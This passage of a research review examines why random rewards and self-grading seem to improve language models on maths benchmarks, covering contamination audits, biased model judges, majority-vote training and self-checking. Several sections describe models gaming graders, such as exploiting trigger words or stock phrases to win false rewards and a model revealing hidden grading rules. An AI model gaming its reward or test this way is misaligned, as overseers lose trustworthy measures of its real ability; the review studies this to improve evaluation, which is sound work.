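Wu and colleagues then tested whether random rewards still work when recall is impossible. They wrote a program to generate a set of arithmetic problems called RandomCalculation. The program starts with the whole numbers 0 to 100 and fractions, squares and cubes made from them. It builds longer expressions by joining two shorter ones with addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, chosen at random. RandomCalculation has 20 subsets, one for each length from one to 20 steps, with 1,000 problems each.

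One of the five-step problems is

45² − (94/6) / ((76/4)/(19/5) − 35³) + 81²,

and its answer is 8586.00036544592. A model working without a calculator will almost never produce all those digits, so a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise would nearly always be 0. Wu and colleagues used a graded reward instead:

r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1),

where a is the model's answer, b is the correct one, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Half the reward depends on the absolute error and half on the relative error. For the problem above, an answer of 8586 earns 0.9998, and an answer of 8500, about 1% off, earns 0.495.

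They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on the other 300, once with five-step problems and once with ten-step problems.

- With correct rewards, the model improved steadily. Its average reward passed the level that the untrained model reached with the best of 16 attempts.
- With random rewards or wrong labels, training was unstable. The model stayed near its starting level or improved slightly on five-step problems, which the team put down to learning the format. The small gains faded on ten-step problems.
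- With inverted rewards, which give an answer 1 minus its correct reward, performance collapsed quickly.

Wu and colleagues reason that if random rewards worked by drawing out Qwen's mathematical ability, they should also improve its results on uncontaminated problems. They didn't, so the team rejects that explanation and concludes that contamination caused the gains on MATH-500.

This goes too far, because RandomCalculation is a different kind of test from MATH-500, as well as a newer one. A competition problem usually allows several approaches, some of which suit the model better than others, and training on random rewards can make the model use a better one more often. Long arithmetic offers fewer choices. The model has to work through the brackets, and its score depends on how accurately it multiplies and divides. If it has no better approach to switch to, random rewards won't help, whether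 or not MATH-500 had leaked. The experiment also changed the training questions and the scoring, so any of these changes, or the change of test, could explain the missing gain.

The result shows that random rewards don't improve Qwen at everything. It is also a clean example of correct rewards raising performance above the untrained model's best of 16 attempts, on problems it could not have seen.

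The team's other comparison has a similar weakness. They measured how much the model's answers before and after training overlapped in wording, on a scale from 0 to 1. After training on random rewards, the overlap was 0.601 on MATH-500 and 0.251 on ten-step arithmetic. They interpret the high overlap on MATH-500 as recitation of memorised text, but some difference would appear even for problems that had never leaked, because solutions to competition problems share many stock phrases, while two attempts at a long calculation can diverge from the first wrong digit.

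### Looking for stored answers inside the model

*Spurious Rewards Paradox*, which appeared in January 2026 and later at ICML, investigates the recall explanation by examining the model's internals. It studies Qwen2.5-Math-7B before and after training on uninformative rewards, with Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen3-8B for comparison.

Their starting point is perplexity, a measure of how surprised a model is by a text. For an answer of T tokens it is

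perplexity = exp( −(1/T) × Σ log P(token | question and earlier tokens) ).

A perplexity of 1 means the model predicted every token with certainty, and a perplexity of 10 means it was on average as unsure as if choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The team tracked perplexity over 150 steps of training on incorrect rewards. In Qwen, the perplexity of the MATH-500 answers fell while that of the full text rose. They conclude that the model became worse at modelling the questions and better at producing the answers stored with them, which they call the "perplexity paradox". In Llama and OLMo, both perplexities rose. On LiveMathBench, the perplexity of the answers stayed high in Qwen too.

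The contrast between models shows that the effect isn't one this kind of training has on every model. But it doesn't show that recall is the cause, because a model that had become better at solving MATH-500 problems would also assign higher probability to the right answers.

To find where in the network the change happened, the team copied internal signals from the trained model into the untrained one, one layer at a time, and checked whether this restored the correct answers. Each of the 7B model's 28 layers has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which many researchers believe stores facts. Copying the MLP signals restored more correct answers than copying the attention signals. Recovery stayed high up to layer 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. In separate measurements, the MLPs' effect on the output peaked at layers 21 and 22.

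The team proposes a two-part circuit. Layers 18 to 20, the "functional anchor", trigger the retrieval of a stored answer, and the layers from 21 on, the "structural adapters", reshape the model's internal state to carry it. The most likely next token at each layer was consistent with this circuit for one question, whose answer is 4. When the model answered correctly, a signal appeared at layer 19 and the MLP at layer 23 inserted the 4. When it wrongly answered 3, the signal at layer 19 was weaker, though the later layers still pushed towards 4.

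They tested the proposal by resetting the MLP weights of chosen layers in the trained model to their untrained values, then measuring accuracy on "leakage" questions, defined as those the model got wrong before training and right afterwards.

| Weights in the trained model | MATH-500 leakage questions | MinervaMath leakage questions |
|---|---|---|
| All trained | 98% | 88% |
| Layers 18–20 reset | 86% | 72% |
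| Layers 21–22 reset | 92% | 78% |
| All reset (the untrained model) | 78% | 50% |

Resetting layers 18 to 20 removed 12 of the 20 points gained on MATH-500 and 16 of the 38 gained on MinervaMath, a set of 272 science and mathematics problems. These layers contribute to the gain, but keeping the trained weights only in layers 18 to 22 left the model at 46% on MinervaMath, below the untrained model's 50%. The proposed circuit is therefore not enough to produce the gain.

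The bigger difficulty is the definition of leakage. A question can go from wrong to right because the model recalled its answer, but also because training fixed the format or changed the approach, or because of luck in sampling. The untrained model scored 78% on questions it had supposedly got wrong, so the label is imprecise. The team treats MinervaMath as contaminated, but in Wu and colleagues' test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only one of its 272 questions (0.37%) when given the first 60% of each. If the same layers account for the gain on a benchmark with almost no sign of leakage, they may account for other kinds of gain too.

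One behavioural result in the study is more direct evidence of recall. After training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed more of the MATH-500 questions in the wrong-to-right group from a fragment and answered more of those fragments correctly. There was no such rise on LiveMathBench. The team chose the group because the model answered those questions correctly after training. This favours the trained model's answers but should have less effect on how well it reproduces the questions' wording.

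A further experiment roughly estimates how much of the gain depends on the circuit. The team trained a simple classifier on the signals at layer 19 to detect questions that looked leaked, and halved the activity of 50 selected neurons in that layer whenever the classifier fired. It fired on 79 of the 128 MATH-500 questions that had gone from wrong to right, and 19 of the 128 answers became wrong. It never fired on AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench. On another recent benchmark it fired on 3 of 100 questions, and accuracy fell by one point. The intervention's selectivity counts in its favour, but 109 of the 128 gains remained. Either recall accounts for a minority of the gains or the neurons hold only part of what the model stored. The classifier may also respond to the style of MATH-500 questions instead of to memory.

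Qwen3-8B completed questions from fragments and improved under incorrect rewards, as Qwen2.5-Math-7B did, but in the copying experiment its results were closer to those of Llama and OLMo. Qwen3-8B is a deeper network, and the change in its MLP components peaked at layer 33. The team interprets these results as a weaker version of the same mechanism. A simpler reading is that Qwen3-8B relies less on stored answers and that more of its gain came from other causes.

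### Gains that recall can't explain

Some gains from random rewards came on questions the model could not have memorized, such as the generated word problems of Mao and colleagues and the logic questions in *Mirage or Method?*. Chen and colleagues also saw gains with a Llama model and QwQ-32B, but these are weaker evidence that random rewards can help without recall, because contamination may have affected at least the Llama model.

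Even on LiveMathBench, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved slightly after training with uninformative rewards. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* reports that the model improved on the same questions under correct, incorrect and random rewards, and attributes this to format and to abilities the model already had. This explanation allows for two sources of gain, and the disagreement is about how much each contributes on a contaminated test.

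The published results don't establish how much of the gains comes from recall and how much from format and approach, but they set some limits. Recall can't explain the gains on generated problems. Format and approach can't easily explain why Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained about 10 points on AIME 2024 and almost nothing on AIME 2025 under the same random rewards, unless the 2025 problems were harder for it in some other way. On MATH-500, where the model can recall more than half the questions, both probably contribute.

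### Audits of newer models

Later audits use different tests and sometimes disagree. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) used a method called CoDeC, which compares the probability a model assigns to a test question alone with the probability it assigns after other questions from the same benchmark. Related examples normally make a question easier to predict, so CoDeC counts a question as memorised if they make it harder to predict. For Qwen3-4B, it flagged 45.9% of the MATH benchmark and 28.2% of GSM8K. For Pythia-1.4B, an older model whose training data predates both benchmarks, it flagged 14.9% and 1.3%. The 14.9% suggests that the method produces false positives, although some MATH problems come from older contests and may already have been online.

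CoDeC scored Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct higher for contamination than Qwen3-4B, at 51.2% on MATH and 34.9% on GSM8K. The recall explanation assumes that Qwen is contaminated and Llama is mostly clean, since random rewards helped Qwen models but not Llama models. If Llama is as contaminated as its CoDeC scores suggest, contamination can't account for the difference. Wu and colleagues studied older and larger Llama models with a different test, so the two findings don't directly contradict each other. But the two tests can give very different results for the same model. CoDeC flagged 45.9% of MATH for Qwen3-4B, while in Wu and colleagues' test the model completed only 5.2% of MATH-500 questions when given the first 60% of each.

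*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* avoids a weakness of the fragment test, which gives the model part of the text it is supposed to recall. The researchers gave four new base models a few solved examples and one question, then let them keep writing past the answer. Some then wrote out other questions from the same test set, with answers, in the original order. One reproduced a programming task, including its misspelling of "example". The researchers counted a test item as leaked only if the whole question and its reference answer matched.

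| Base model | Leaked: GSM8K | Leaked: MATH-500 | Leaked: HumanEval (programming) | Average score lost if leaked items count as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.8% | 0.0% | 9.1% | 1.5 points |
| Hy3-preview | 5.1% | 0.0% | 6.7% | 1.3 points |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 4.4% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 5.0 points |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 80.1% | 0.0% | 96.3% | 16.6 points |

Counting leaked items as wrong moved ERNIE-5.5-Flash's average across 20 benchmarks from the highest of the four models to the lowest, and cut its GSM8K score from 91.2% to 17.2%. This adjustment is deliberately harsh, since the model could probably have solved some of the leaked problems anyway.

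The zeros for MATH-500 are weaker evidence than the high figures elsewhere, because a model trained on the same problems scattered over many web pages may not reproduce them in order, as a model trained on the whole test file might. Matches can also occasionally suggest that a model has seen a question when it hasn't. All four models scored between 12.6% and 14.4% on WinoGrande, which consists of near-identical pairs of sentences, so a model can produce the second of a pair without having seen it.

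Contamination can also enter after pretraining. The same team repeated an earlier study of Kimi-K3.1-Pro on Terminal-Bench, a set of computer tasks whose grading rules are hidden from the model. The model stated hidden rules while working on 9 of the 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. An automatic judge identified these cases, and a model could guess some rules, but the increase between versions suggests that the contamination came from later training. Researchers who start a self-improvement experiment from a released model can't assume that the model is uncontaminated.

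### Controls for recall

The simplest control is a test written after the model's training data ends. AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench serve this purpose for Qwen2.5, but both are small and hard. Before further training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 6.9% on the first and 9.5% on the second, so a method that improves results on easier problems may not raise scores on them. A flat score can mean that recall no longer helps or that the problems are too hard for the model. These tests also stop working as controls for later models. A model released in 2026 may have AIME 2025 in its training data, and developers don't always publish the date when that data ends.

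Generated problems don't go out of date in the same way, because a program can produce new ones for every experiment. But their range is limited, since a program can easily write and check arithmetic or logic puzzles but not good competition problems. Developers can also train on the output of a public generator, so a model may have practiced that exact type of question even if it can't recall the answers. OLMo-2's training data, for example, included word problems in the style of the generated ones that Mao and colleagues used.

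Changing the numbers or wording of existing problems keeps the test closer to the original. The programming benchmark MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 familiar tasks and updates the tests to match. *Benchleaking* reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the originals to 62.5% on the altered tasks, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the drop may have come from added difficulty, since a new requirement can add work. In mathematics, changing a number can likewise turn a neat answer into an awkward one. Altered problems can also fail to detect memorisation, because a model that has memorised the method will handle new numbers well. The accuracy that Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept when Shao and colleagues changed the numbers is therefore evidence against pure recall of answers, but it is consistent with recall of solutions.

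Comparing gains instead of scores reduces the problem of difficulty. A researcher can test the model before and after training on both versions and calculate

gain from recall ≈ gain on original problems − gain on altered problems.

If the altered problems are somewhat harder, they lower scores both before and after training. The estimate is still rough, because a harder test can also make a real gain look smaller.

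When a model's training data is public, anyone can search it for the test questions. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) included Olmo-3 partly for this reason. A search for exact wording will miss paraphrases and translations, and finding no matches in Olmo-3's data does not show whether Qwen was trained on the questions.

Researchers could split the MATH-500 test set into the questions that Qwen2.5-Math-7B completes from a fragment before it is trained with random rewards and those it doesn't, then measure the gain from that training on each group. If the gain comes from recall, it should be concentrated in the first group. The remembered questions may also be easier or more typical, so researchers should compare the two groups on a second model that doesn't remember them.

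## Models that grade their own work

Testing a model on new questions prevents it from recalling answers, but its answers still have to be graded. In many self-improvement methods, the model does some of the grading. Its grades may supply the reward during training, and researchers may also use its grades, or those of a similar model, to judge afterwards whether the training worked.

If the model judges itself only during training, it may learn the wrong things, but a final test scored against correct answers will show this. If the same judge also gives the final score, the problem will go undetected. Training makes answers that the judge rates highly more common, so the final score should rise whether or not its ratings are accurate, which makes any claim of improvement based on that score circular.

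### How a judge's score can rise without better answers

*Checking the Checkers* gives error rates for a language model that marked MATH-500 answers. That review puts the share of wrong answers it accepted at 33.6% and the share of right answers it rejected at 16.2%. If a model gets a fraction a of the questions right, the judge's score for it is therefore

judge's score = 0.838 × a + 0.336 × (1 − a).

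When accuracy is 50%, the judge's score is about 59%. If training then teaches the model to write wrong answers that look better, so that the judge accepts 70% of them, and accuracy falls to 45%, the judge's score rises to about 76%. That is a 17-point increase despite a five-point drop in accuracy.

Some models used as judges are easy to fool. *Checking the Checkers* reports that adding a single symbol or a stock opening phrase led Llama-3-70B to accept 80.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 14.6% for GPT-4o. In one training run that used a judge with this weakness, 94% of the trained model's outputs ended up as just the words "Thought Process:".

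Using a different model for the final score helps only if it has different faults. Let Δq be the true change in quality, Δb the change in whatever the training judge wrongly likes, and λ the extent to which the final judge likes the same thing. Then

measured gain = Δq + λ × Δb.

λ is 1 with the same judge and close to 0 with an exact answer checker. Most published evaluations that use another language model as the judge fall in between, and few include an estimate of λ. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study in which nine leading judges made such similar mistakes that together they were worth about two independent votes.

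Some methods deliberately make the judge used in training more like the one used in evaluation. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes a model that grades its own training answers with the judging instructions of AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, two public evaluations. A higher AlpacaEval score after such training is weak evidence of better answers, because the model was trained with the same judging instructions that the test uses. Yang and colleagues want to go further and automate evaluation throughout the self-improvement loop, arguing that fixed tests go out of date and human grading doesn't scale. Both complaints are fair, but an automated evaluator inside the loop needs a check from outside it.

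### Biases of model judges

Early work on language-model judges, from 2023, found that they agreed closely with people but were influenced by an answer's position in the prompt and favoured longer answers and their own text. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) summarises this history and warns that a simple comparison of scores can confuse bias with quality. A strong model may give its own answers high marks because they are good.

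*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) compared the average scores ten current models gave their own answers with those they gave other models' answers. Kimi K2.6 scored its own answers 1.09 points higher, GPT-5.5 0.86 higher and Claude Opus 4.7 0.51 higher. Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points lower, and the smaller Qwen3.6-35B-A3B 0.90 lower. The other five differences were not statistically significant. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the experiment controlled for other differences between the answers. The paper also found that telling a judge an answer is its own, or another model's, can raise or lower the score.

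*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a stricter test of self-preference, which measures how much more likely a judge is to pick its own inferior answer than a similarly inferior answer from a comparable model. Without that comparison, mistakes on hard questions can look like self-preference. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measured self-preference against grades from three outside models, swapping the order of the answers and limiting their length. It found that the style of the answers and the judge's later training both affect the bias, though its reference grades also came from language models.

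In self-rewarding training, the model marks only its own answers, so self-preference cancels out if it is a flat bonus for the model's own text. A preference for familiar wording may remain. Several studies cited in *Who Judges Matters* link self-preference to how predictable a judge finds a text. A judge that prefers familiar wording would favour the most typical of its own answers, which would push training towards what the model already does. The flat bonus doesn't cancel in a final comparison where the model judges its own answers against another model's.

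Length is the best-known bias, and judges are often instructed to resist it. The judge prompt for the chat evaluation MT-Bench, reproduced in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), includes an instruction not to let length or order influence the verdict. Such instructions may not work, so AlpacaEval also publishes a length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the difference in length between the answers. This can change a ranking, as in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), where one version of the model Zephyr led another by 2.2 points on raw win rate but trailed it by 0.6 points after the adjustment.

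The evidence on confident or polished style is less direct. The stock openings that mislead judges make an answer look carefully reasoned but add no content. *Checking the Checkers* also describes an experiment that trained a model against a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. Rephrasing the trained model's answers removed 43% of the gain in reward. The rephrasing may also have damaged some sound arguments, but a score based on logic should depend little on wording.

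### Self-rewarding training

Yuan and colleagues trained Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model, on its own grades for three rounds. Each round used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer of a pair more likely relative to the other. They report that the model's answers and its judging both improved, and that the trained model beat Claude 2, Gemini Pro and a 2023 version of GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard.

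The marking guide alone could favour long answers. An answer earns one point for being relevant, even if it is incomplete, another for addressing a substantial portion of the question, and a third for answering its basic elements in a useful way. An answer that covers more of the question earns more points, and none of these three criteria requires the content to be true.

The win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 20.4%. These rates aren't corrected for answer length, so it's unclear how much of the gain would remain if they were. Yuan and colleagues also compared answers themselves, without the GPT-4 judge, but they built the method, and people can prefer long answers too.

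The gains look weakest where an answer is either right or wrong. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that self-rewarding methods of this kind perform poorly on mathematics. That may be because the training used general instructions and few mathematical ones. The judge may also recognise a helpful manner more easily than a correct proof. The original experiment supports only the claim that training made the answers more attractive to GPT-4. Some of that is probably real helpfulness, but the win rate can't show how much.

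*Checking the Checkers* shows that changing the grader can reverse a result. In one experiment, a model trained against a rubric, a list of criteria that a strong judge applied to each answer. Judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The strong judge applied the criteria competently, but the criteria left out much of what makes an answer good.

### Voting instead of judging

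Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) rewards answers that match the model's most common answer, instead of having the model rate their quality. Zuo and colleagues identified the most common answer among 64 and trained on 32 of them. Length and style can't directly influence which answer is most common, but the model is still grading its own work, by how often it gives each answer.

On AIME 2024, the vote chose the correct answer for only 37% of the questions at the start of training, yet the model improved. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to what they call a "Lucky Hit". When the label is wrong, most wrong answers don't match it either, so they still correctly receive a reward of 0. As a result, 92% of the individual rewards were correct.

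The 92% reward accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems, because rewards can be mostly accurate and still teach the model nothing. The untrained model got 12.9% of answers right, so giving every answer a reward of 0 would have been correct about 87% of the time. The effect of training depends on which answers get a reward of 1. Zuo and colleagues report that the most common answer made up 16.6% of the untrained model's answers, or about 11 of 64. If that answer is wrong on some question and three of the others are right, the rewards are wrong for 14 answers and correct for 50. That is 78% accuracy, but training makes only wrong answers more likely.

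Scattered mistakes do help TTRL in another way. If a model gives the right answer 15% of the time and never repeats a mistake, the vote reliably picks the right answer. The vote fails when the model gives one particular wrong answer more often than the right one.

### A favourite error, round by round

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what majority voting does to one question over many updates. The group includes the lead author of TTRL. If an update ran to its optimum, it would multiply the probability of the majority answer by a constant factor and rescale the rest:

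new p = p × k / (p × k + 1 − p),

where p is the probability of the majority answer and k depends on how tightly the training holds the model to its previous version. Real updates go only part of the way.

For example, a model might give one particular wrong answer to a question 40% of the time, the correct answer 30% of the time, and various other answers the rest of the time, with k = 2.

| Round | Wrong majority answer | Correct answer | Other answers |
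|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 57% | 21% | 21% |
| 2 | 73% | 14% | 14% |
| 3 | 84% | 8% | 8% |
| 5 | 96% | 2% | 2% |

The average reward is the share of answers that match the majority answer, so it climbs from 0.40 to 0.96 while accuracy on the question drops from 30% to 2%. A researcher who tracked only the reward would think the model was improving greatly. He et al. prove that if the majority answer stays the same and each update raises its probability, the model ends up giving that answer every time.

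Luck in sampling can change the outcome. According to *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, a vote can be wrong because the model's most probable answer is wrong or because a different answer happens to win in the sample. In the example, the correct answer would win about one in six samples of 64. If that happened in the first round, the correct answer would rise to 46% and become the most probable. Taking more samples makes these chance results rarer, whether they help or hurt, but does not correct the model when its most probable answer is wrong.

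The majority answer is often wrong on hard questions. According to the review *Checking the Checkers*, *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* found wrong majorities on 25.85% of MATH-500 questions and 73.33% of AIME 2024 questions. The review also covers a study that pooled results from three models trained on majority votes. The models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and learned to solve only 0.7%, yet average accuracy stayed flat or rose. This can happen because accuracy rises towards 100% on problems where the majority answer is correct.

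### What happens in longer training

He and colleagues looked for the same effect in practice by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 MATH-500 problems, one at a time, with the model's own confidence as the reward. On 22 of them, training made the model more confident in its most probable answer without changing whether that answer was correct. On the other three, the most probable answer went from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once.

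Training with majority voting as the reward, on a set of about 17,000 mathematics questions, at first matched or beat training with correct answers on three contest benchmarks. Then the voting reward kept rising while reward accuracy and test scores fell. *Checking the Checkers* reports that reward accuracy in one such run fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps. Tuning delayed the decline, but training still collapsed at around 1,000 steps with the most stable settings.

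How a model fails depends on the reward it uses to grade itself. In a comparison by He and colleagues, all five rewards rose as training intended, but performance declined slowly under majority voting and one measure of certainty. A reward equal to the probability of the whole answer made answers very short, because every extra token lowers that probability. Two rewards based on average entropy made the model repeat itself, because repeated text is easy to predict.

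He and colleagues report evidence on the other side. They trained the model on six problems, one at a time, where its most highly rewarded answer was mostly wrong, and its answers to two other problems still went from wrong to right. They conclude that training on a small set changes a model too little to do general damage and can help even when the labels are wrong, so test-time training is a safe use of these rewards. However, the two test problems were the same two that had gone from wrong to right when the model trained on them directly, so the experimenters had reason to expect success. The result shows that such gains can happen, but six training problems and two test problems are too few to show how often.

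### Random and systematic errors

The harm from a self-judge's errors depends more on their pattern than on their number. *Checking the Checkers* calls an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right. An error is systematic if its probability also depends on some other property of the answer, such as its format or a keyword. The model can learn to trigger systematic errors by producing that property, but it can't learn to trigger random ones.

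For random errors, the strength of the training signal is proportional to

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of right answers rejected).

A perfect checker has J = 1 and a coin flip has J = 0. The MATH-500 judge above has a J of about 0.50. If an otherwise perfect checker reverses 40% of its verdicts at random, J is 0.2, and the model should learn more slowly but still in the right direction. In an experiment that reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed, which the theory doesn't explain. The theory also predicts no gain from coin-flip rewards, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved under random rewards, an exception that depends on what the model could already do.

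Systematic grading errors can do much more damage than random ones, even when they are far rarer at the start. In a controlled arithmetic task, experimenters altered the checker so that it wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with an unaltered checker. When the checker instead wrongly accepted answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The model didn't exploit a trigger word that worked only half the time.

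A wrong majority vote caused by unlucky sampling behaves roughly like a random error, but a wrong answer that the model favours is a systematic one. The model doesn't have to discover what earns the false reward, because it is the answer the model already gives most often. *Checking the Checkers* makes the general point that when labels come from the model being trained, its errors are systematic by construction, because no independent source exists to expose them. More samples or a stricter agreement threshold can reduce only the random errors. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer only when agreement is strong, which removes many doubtful labels but keeps the confident mistakes.

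### Training on the test questions

TTRL has a separate problem even when every vote is correct, because it trains on the same unlabelled questions it is later tested on. Zuo and colleagues ran 80 episodes on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. If an episode is one pass through the set, the model produced more than 5,000 answers to each problem before the test.

TTRL is a legitimate way to answer a fixed batch of questions, but its score doesn't measure how well the model would do on the next batch, which is how readers usually interpret a benchmark score. The score also isn't comparable with that of a model that saw each question once. Zuo and colleagues found that TTRL came close to training on the MATH-500 questions with their correct answers, and they took this as a sign of the method's efficiency. A simpler explanation is that the model's majority vote is usually right on MATH-500, so training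 on the vote gives the model most of the correct answers.

The vote may also recover leaked answers. Suppose a model has stored the answer to a contest problem but gives it only 15% of the time, and its wrong answers are scattered. The stored answer wins the vote, and training then makes the model give it almost every time. This would look like a large gain in reasoning on AIME 2024, where TTRL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 12.9% to 40.2%. Nobody has measured how much of that gain leaked answers explain. The same model's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

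Part of the rest is probably repair of a bad baseline. Zuo and colleagues split MATH-500 by difficulty and trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on each level:

| Difficulty level | Before | After TTRL | Average answer length, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 25.9% | 71.2% | 2,339 → 624 tokens |
| 3 | 36.3% | 76.3% | 2,121 → 672 tokens |
| 5 (hardest) | 22.3% | 39.2% | 1,751 → 985 tokens |

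The model solved fewer of the easiest problems than of the middling ones, so a lack of mathematical knowledge doesn't explain its failures on the easiest. Its answers to those problems averaged 2,339 tokens under a cap of 3,072, so many must have reached the cap before finishing. Voting rewards answers that finish, and the largest gains came where the model had rambled most. Zuo and colleagues interpret the smaller gains on hard problems as a lack of prior knowledge, which is compatible with this explanation. The gains aren't limited to cases of rambling, since Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also rose from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500. But when Shao and colleagues ran TTRL on ten models, it often gave no gain outside the Qwen family.

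Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, offer a useful comparison. They rewarded models for low entropy, so the judge was the model's own certainty, and they also trained on the test questions, except on GSM8K, which has separate training questions. They included a control that rewarded only the correct format. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the scores were:

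| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 90.6% | 76.2% | 11.0% | 50.2% |
| Format only | 91.3% | 77.4% | 15.6% | 52.8% |
| Random | 91.0% | 77.4% | 15.6% | 52.8% |
| Majority vote | 93.3% | 82.2% | 17.2% | 55.9% |
| Own confidence | 91.1% | 82.3% | 27.0% | 57.7% |

Random rewards did no better than the format reward, and both self-judges beat them, so the self-judges' information was useful here. On GSM8K, the one test with separate training questions, the confidence reward gained half a point and the format reward gained slightly more. Among the six models in the study, the confidence reward beat the format reward on GSM8K by about ten points for Mistral-7B and by no more than one point for the others. These results are a reason to hold some questions back, though they don't prove that the gains elsewhere depend on training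 on the test questions. Most of the models already scored above 85% on GSM8K and had little room to improve. A researcher can train on half of an unlabelled test set and report results on the other half, and the only drawback is a smaller sample.

### Self-checking compared with a perfect answer key

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) tests how much a model loses by checking its own work instead of using a perfect checker. It uses Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which each person either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver has to work out who is which from their statements. Every puzzle has one solution that a program can check, and adding people makes the puzzle harder.

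The model wrote eight solutions to each puzzle and then, under a different prompt, judged each solution 16 times. A solution counted as good if at least 60% of the verdicts were "correct" and bad if at least 60% were "incorrect". The rest were dropped. The model then trained with DPO on pairs of good and bad solutions. The comparison run was the same, except that a program with the answers judged the solutions. All models trained on puzzles with two or three people and were tested on puzzles with up to eight. The test always used the true solutions, so the self-judge played no part in the final scoring.

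In one variant, the model wrote feedback on a solution it had rejected, revised the solution, and used the rejected and accepted versions as a pair.

| Model | Before | Self-checked, best threshold | Self-checked with revision | Perfect marking | Share of the perfect-marking gain reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% | 13% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% | 72% |
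| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 17.3% | 19.4% | 19.4% | 30.6% | 16% |

Qi and colleagues report that the 12B model reached 98.5% of the score it got from perfect marking, but that figure includes the model's starting score of 47.5%. The last column counts only the gain, and the model achieved 87% of the gain from perfect marking. That is still impressive, though perfect marking added just 6.1 points to this model, so there was little room for a gap.

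Model size doesn't fully explain the gains, since the 7B Qwen model gained much less than the 4B Gemma. The 1B result is worse than the table suggests. At the default threshold of 60%, the model dropped from 7.8% to 5.6%, and it did better than the untrained model only at the strictest of four thresholds. Choosing that threshold after seeing the results uses the correct answers.

The researchers also tested each judge on 50 right and 50 wrong solutions. Before training, the 4B model approved 26 of the right ones and 21 of the wrong ones, a J of 0.10. The 1B model approved 16 and 15, a J of 0.02, which is close to chance. After one round of training, the 4B model approved 31 and 9, and its J rose to 0.44. The self-judge did improve in this case, and the researchers could show it because they had the correct answers. Revision also helped the 4B model. On 100 of its solutions, one round of revision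 repaired 27 wrong ones and spoiled 12 right ones. For the 1B model, the two numbers were close together.

Repeating the loop narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Three self-checked rounds took the 4B model to 44.1%, and moving from easier to harder puzzles took it to 44.8%. Two rounds of perfect marking with an answer key, on the same easier-to-harder schedule, took it to 53.3%. After one self-checked round, a single round of perfect marking raised the model from 40.7% to 53.2%. After two self-checked rounds, it raised the model from 43.3% to 52.6%.

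Outside the puzzles, the gains were small. After training on 20,000 self-marked questions of mixed kinds, Gemma 3 4B went from 75.8% to 77.4% on MATH-500 and from 89.2% to 89.0% on GSM8K. Qi and colleagues suspect that the model can't reliably judge open-ended solutions. By their own figures, though, the 4B judge was right about 81% to 89% of the time on mathematics and only 53% to 60% on the puzzles, where the model gained most. The model may simply have had less left to gain on MATH-500. They admit they couldn't separate the judge's errors from the effect of training on a different mix of questions, since the training questions had no answers to check against.

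### Keeping the judge honest

The simplest control is a final grader that was not used in training, and neither were its prompt, its rubric or closely related models. Where an exact check exists, researchers should use it. A rule-based checker of mathematical answers mostly errs by rejecting correct answers in odd formats. In the MATH-500 comparison above, it rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. Such errors can make better formatting look like learning, but the model can't raise its score by writing persuasive wrong answers.

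When essays and advice can't be checked exactly, a second language model is a weaker safeguard than it appears. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment in which a model trained against a reasoning judge also got undeservedly high scores from the stronger "gold" judge that was supposed to catch it, and reached a win rate of 89.6% on creative writing. Blind grading by people who didn't build the method is better. Papers should report a length-controlled score next to the raw one, along with the average answer length before and after training.

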